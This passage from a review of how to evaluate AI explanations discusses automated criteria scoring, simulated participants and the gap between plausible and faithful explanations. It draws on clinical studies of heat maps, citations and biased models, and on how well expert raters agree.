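4. It gives each claim the best score of any group it belongs to, with 0 for rejected or unrelated claims, and averages the scores of all the claims.

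For example, an explanation with five claims might have two full matches, one partial match, one irrelevant claim and one invented claim. Its score would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5, or 0.5.

T-FIX is appealing because, once the criteria exist, it can score thousands of new explanations without taking more of the experts' time. By comparison, Havaldar and colleagues cite an earlier project in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses, and another that needed four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers.

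The evidence that the scores match experts' judgement is weaker. Two people checked each of 35 explanations, five per task, and found the final scoring 92% accurate, but they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.41. They were AI experts, doctoral students in machine learning who co-wrote the paper, and the domain experts had trained them for the job. The domain experts themselves reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the scores, though the medical tasks needed extra work first.

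The experts' disagreements with T-FIX show what it can miss. T-FIX gave full marks to an explanation that fading at all wavelengths supported the label "Type Ia supernova". The astronomy experts would have given it only partial credit, because other short-lived events in the sky fade in the same way. The experts may also have shaped the criteria less than it seems. A language model drafted the criteria from published research, and the experts left about 90% unchanged. The draft may have been very good, or the experts may have found it easier to approve a list than to think of what was missing.

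Even a perfect match with experts' criteria would not estimate the explanation effect or show that the explanation will improve experts' decisions. A high-scoring explanation could contain only what a dermatologist already knows. It could also be unfaithful, because T-FIX checks it against the case and the prediction but not against the model's workings. A low score may still be a good reason to revise an explanation before showing it to experts.

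### Simulated participants

Researchers can also use language models in place of human participants. *ConSim* (2025) did this to test how well explanations help someone predict another model's output. It cites evidence that such studies tend to reach the same conclusions as studies with people, but presents the method as a way to decide which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for them.

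As with lay participants, a larger sample of simulated participants reduces noise but not bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a question to which 40% of real people would say yes but 60% of simulated people do. After about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval no longer includes the true 40%, and further answers narrow it around 60%.

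They then estimated how many real people each of eight language models was worth. On 385 questions about Americans' opinions, the best model, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to reproduce how often students answer correctly, each was worth about 20 or fewer. The mathematics questions are closer to a study of explanations, because the simulation has to make the same mistakes as people. Stronger models have appeared since, but a model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily better at reproducing students' mistakes.

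The method for calculating these numbers needs real people's answers to similar questions. For a simulated dermatologist, those answers must come from real dermatologists, so researchers still need to recruit them.

Evidence on simulated expertise is discouraging. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes research in which several language models imitated people from the same set of descriptions. The researchers expected the wording of a choice to influence simulated economists less than simulated lay people (a weaker framing effect). Only one model produced this difference. A team using a different model could have concluded that expertise makes no difference.

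*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) also lists the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format among the details that change a simulation's results. It concludes that researchers who want to make claims about people have to show that the simulation matches them. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, provide a way to check this. They rebuild 12 published experiments and compare simulated participants with the original human ones on the size and statistical significance of the effects. A similar collection of studies with radiologists or fraud analysts would be more useful for explainable AI.

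Simulations can also miss problems that arise when people use a system. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a randomised study of members of the public who used language models for medical help. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes gave misleading information back. Simulated conversations had not predicted these problems.

A safer use for simulated participants is to test a study before real people take part, as *UnexpectedParrots* proposes. If a simulated dermatologist misreads a question or finds two answers that both fit, the researchers can look at the wording again. They don't have to believe that the simulated dermatologist resembles a real one, because they can check for themselves whether the question is unclear. Testing this way costs very little, and a team with only 15 dermatologists per group needs to avoid losing any of them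 to a badly worded question.

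## What experts' ratings and decisions can fail to show

The quickest way for a team to use its 15 dermatologists is to show them some explanations and ask whether they are right. But an explanation can be plausible to an expert without being faithful, which means matching "the causal behaviour of the model" (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*). A dermatologist can judge plausibility by looking, but she can't work out from her knowledge of moles how a network computed its output.

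### A true explanation that looks wrong

Suppose a model learns to detect pneumonia from two hospitals' chest X-rays. The first hospital puts a small marker in the corner of every image. Pneumonia appears in 40% of its images but 5% of the other hospital's, so the model learns to treat the marker as a sign of pneumonia. The first hospital then sends an X-ray with a cloudy patch in one lung, and the model labels it pneumonia.

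A radiologist sees two heat maps for this prediction. She rejects as nonsense the one that highlights the marker, which the model relied on, and approves of the one that highlights the cloudy patch, which the model ignored. Researchers who chose between the two methods by her ratings would pick the one that hides the model's reliance on the marker.

| | Heat map colours the cloudy patch | Heat map colours the marker |
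|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the patch** | Looks right and is faithful | Looks wrong and is unfaithful |
| **Model relies on the marker** | Looks right but is unfaithful | Looks wrong but is faithful |

A radiologist can judge whether a saliency map highlights a medically plausible part of the image, but she can't tell by inspecting the map whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model relied on. If the map highlights a marker on the image, she knows that something is wrong, but either the model relied on the marker or the map misrepresents the model. A lay person can't judge faithfulness by inspection either, and may not know which parts of the image should be highlighted.

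Real models have faults like this. *Mask of Truth* describes medical-image models that rely on irrelevant parts of the picture and so seem better than they are until someone tests them on outside data. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of an intensive-care model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that the patient would soon die.

Another model, discussed in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients had died less often in the training data because they had received especially aggressive treatment in intensive care. A doctor who read "low risk because of asthma" would be right to reject the model's advice, even though the explanation described the model accurately.

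Even a faithful heat map can give an expert a false belief about what the model used. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2023) points out that a dermatologist who finds a relevant feature in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it. But the model may have used something else in the same area, such as a surgical skin mark. Expertise could make this mistake more likely, because an expert can think of more good reasons to highlight a spot.

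### Tests that can show faithfulness

To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change the input and see whether the output changes. They could cover the marker with a grey square and run the model again. If the pneumonia score falls from 0.91 to 0.30, while covering the cloudy patch lowers it only to 0.88, the map that coloured the marker was the faithful one. However, the model might be reacting to the square itself, since an image with a grey square over one corner is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers should therefore also add the marker to images from the other hospital and see whether the score rises.

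Another check is to scramble the model's learned parameters and produce the heat maps again. If the maps hardly change, they cannot have described what the model had learned. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many heat-map methods produce explanations that don't depend on the model. Researchers can also plant a fault during training, as in the tennis-racket example, and see which explanations reveal it.

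The same logic applies outside medicine. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) explains the decisions of control software that plans several hours ahead. The software might turn on a greenhouse's heating while the air is still warm because it predicts that the temperature will later fall below a limit. The method can test this explanation without relying on whether anyone finds it convincing. It removes the limit and has the software plan again. If the new plan changes the heating and lets the temperature fall below the old limit, the limit was a cause of the original decision.

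A covering test can show that a model relies on a feature, but experts are still needed to judge whether it should. Anyone can see that a corner marker shouldn't matter, but recognizing what is wrong with the asthma rule requires medical knowledge.

### Clinicians who saw signs of a fault

The radiologist in the example noticed that something was wrong, but clinicians in a large American experiment saw similar signs of a fault and were misled anyway. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), mentioned earlier, studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

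Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six AI predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
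|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A coloured area over the bones is harder to interpret than one over a corner marker. Radiologists might have done better, but the participants were the sort of people who would use such a system on a ward.

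### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Language models can support an answer by quoting medical sources. Unlike the explanations discussed so far, these quotations provide evidence for the answer rather than describe how the model reached it. But doctors can use either to decide whether to accept the advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw an answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

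Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The average does not show that their responses differed greatly depending on what they thought of the citations.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
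| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

No passage could have established a wrong answer, but a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing. This failure is more worrying than misreading a heat map, because we expect experts to be good at reading sources critically.

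The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, however, and the researchers did not control which citations looked supportive. A physician who was already changing her mind may have rated the passages more generously. A study would have to assign good and poor citations at random to show that the citations caused the errors. The cause of the overall gain is also unclear, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered its own answers without seeing CORA's.

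### Physicians who trusted a false label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested AI advice without any explanation. In the study, 223 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 patients with an invented disease, and then saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The labels were false, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

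In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The physicians rated it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. They had given it to 89% of the highly sensitive group and 56% of the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. These physicians rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

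In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public showed the same pattern. This is evidence against assuming that a medical degree protects people from bad advice. But the disease was invented, so physicians could not apply their medical knowledge, just as the construction executives could not apply their industry knowledge in the laboratory auction. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real decisions. They also recruited through Prolific and relied on participants' word that they were doctors. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, which used real diseases, physicians seemed to resist wrong advice, though their accuracy was already low and could not fall much further.

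### What experts say about explanations and how they perform

Professionals' opinions of an explanation are not a reliable guide to its effect. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They saw 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. The first stage had no AI, the second added a model's estimate, and the third added heat maps and similar-looking parts of the model's training images.

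The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and then to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Confidence rose slightly at both steps, although some participants may have felt more confident in the third stage simply because they had already done the task twice.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, one by 4.6 days. The standard deviation of these changes is about 4.3 days, three times the average gain. Some of that spread is chance, but if much of it is real, a hospital can't assume that explanations that help clinicians on average will help a particular clinician. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit.

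Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful did tend to have improved more with them (a correlation of 0.74). But one participant improved by 2.8 days despite not understanding why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages, and the participant who got worse by 4.6 days had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age.

The task was also unusual for sonographers, who normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. According to the paper, nobody is an expert at judging age by appearance alone.

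Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. The AI's suggestions shifted their prescriptions, but adding a list of the most important features didn't shift them further. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. The researchers therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations in clinical experts.

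These two results are compatible because the studies compared opinions with different measures. Nicolson and colleagues measured whether estimates became more accurate, while Nagendran and colleagues measured how close prescriptions were to the AI's suggestion, since there was no agreed correct dose. A doctor might find an explanation very useful because it showed her that she should ignore the AI's advice.

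### Two melanoma studies with different conclusions

The 2023 preprint of the melanoma study described earlier, by Chanda and colleagues, provides a clearer example of dermatologists' opinions improving more than their performance. The 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions in three rounds, with an average balanced accuracy of 72.3% when they saw the AI's label and 73.2% when explanations were added. That gain was not significant (p = 0.34), but their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system both rose significantly. Trust rose more when the AI's reasons overlapped with the clinician's own, so at least part of the effect came from the explanations' plausibility. With explanations, the clinicians also agreed with the AI's wrong labels slightly more often (67.9% versus 63.0%), though this could be chance.

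The later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found the significant gain of 2.8 points reported above. The two studies thus seem to disagree on whether explanations improve accuracy.

The two gains may well be estimates of the same small effect. They differ by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. The published p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.9 points for the first gain and 1.1 for the second. A weighted average of the two gains is about 1.7 points. The samples also differed, since the first study included clinicians who rarely examined moles with a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used for such images. In that study, clinicians with more dermatoscope experience gained slightly more from explanations, but the second study found no such relationship.

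In both studies, clinicians always saw the label alone first, so some or all of either gain could come from seeing the same images a second time. Including more dermatologists would make the estimate more precise but would not rule this out.

### How much expert raters agree

If experts' ratings measured the quality of an explanation, different experts should give similar ratings. One common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha:

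alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers can measure disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. If this averages 1.5 for two raters' scores of the same explanation and 2.0 for scores paired at random, alpha is 1 − 1.5/2.0, or 0.25. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

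Naagarajan and colleagues asked seven people to rate explanations of their control software. Agreement between raters (alpha) on the greenhouse cases they had in common was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for technical accuracy. They agreed least on accuracy, the question for which one would most want an expert.

The raters' mixed backgrounds may have lowered these figures. The paper calls all seven raters experts, but only four were control engineers, while two were psychologists and one was a mathematician. Alpha also falls when the explanations are all about equally good, because chance disagreement is then small and minor differences between raters count for more. Still, if we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, a standard formula suggests that an average clarity score would need about 12 such raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, and an average accuracy score would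 need about 30. Many expert studies have fewer than ten participants.

The paper replies that experts can agree on which of two explanations is better even when their scores differ. When judging which explanation better identified the root cause, the raters preferred the paper's explanations to those from LIME, a standard feature-scoring method, in 68% of comparisons. That is a clear majority but not strong agreement. If each choice independently had a 68% chance of favoring the paper's explanations, two raters would agree only 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

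Experts can also reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. In the 2023 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues compared the features that pairs of clinicians had selected for the same lesion. On a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical lists), the average overlap was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between the AI and clinicians. An explanation that matches one dermatologist's reasons may therefore seem odd to another.

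### Whether lay people's ratings do better

Nothing so far suggests that researchers should ask lay people instead. Researchers can test ratings by including placebic explanations, which contain no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* did this in a Social Security experiment with 189 lay participants in three equal groups. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones that only repeated the answer, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third got useful ones, such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later."

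All three groups then took a test without help. Their choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between the useful and placebic groups was statistically significant. Yet these two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of how well it had explained the cases did not differ significantly.

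Participants who did better on the test were more satisfied with the practice session, whichever explanations they had seen. Ratings may therefore partly reflect how well people think they are doing. Lay people also seem to respond to the mere presence of evidence. The 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues cites earlier work in which adding citations raised trust in a language model's answers, even when the citations were picked at random.

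A pensions adviser would probably have noticed that the placebo explanations were uninformative, but the experiment had no expert group. It also taught people a task instead of asking them to judge advice, so it can't show how much better experts' ratings would be. The fraud analysts made about equally good decisions whether they saw irrelevant facts or the model's actual reasons, which suggests that studies of professionals need placebo conditions too.

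### The reply from those who favour experts

People who favour testing with experts can answer that researchers discovered most of these failures by testing experts. No lay study could have shown that heat maps do not protect hospital clinicians from a biased model, or that physicians in dermatology often give up a correct answer when they think a citation supports a wrong one. On this view, the evidence is a reason to recruit experts and observe what they do rather than rely on their opinions. Nicolson and colleagues take this position and conclude that the clinicians who would use a tool must take part in evaluating it.

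The reply is largely right, provided the experts' task includes wrong advice. If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only their standard model, they would have reported that clinicians did best with AI and explanations together. They would have missed the danger of wrong advice, even with an equally large and well-qualified sample of experts. Researchers also have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because CORA's average gain of nearly 12 points hid the cases in which physicians gave up correct answers.

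Experts' specific objections are still worth collecting. If a doctor objects that a suggested sodium level would kill the patient, other doctors can check that. A score of 3 out of 5 for accuracy is hard to use, especially if the next expert would give a 5.

Like their opinions, experts' decisions can't establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. The false heat map in the pneumonia example might draw a radiologist's attention to a cloudy patch she would otherwise have missed. Her accuracy would improve, and the hospital might reasonably want to keep the map. But the model would still rely on the marker, and it could start missing pneumonia as soon as the hospital changed its X-ray equipment.
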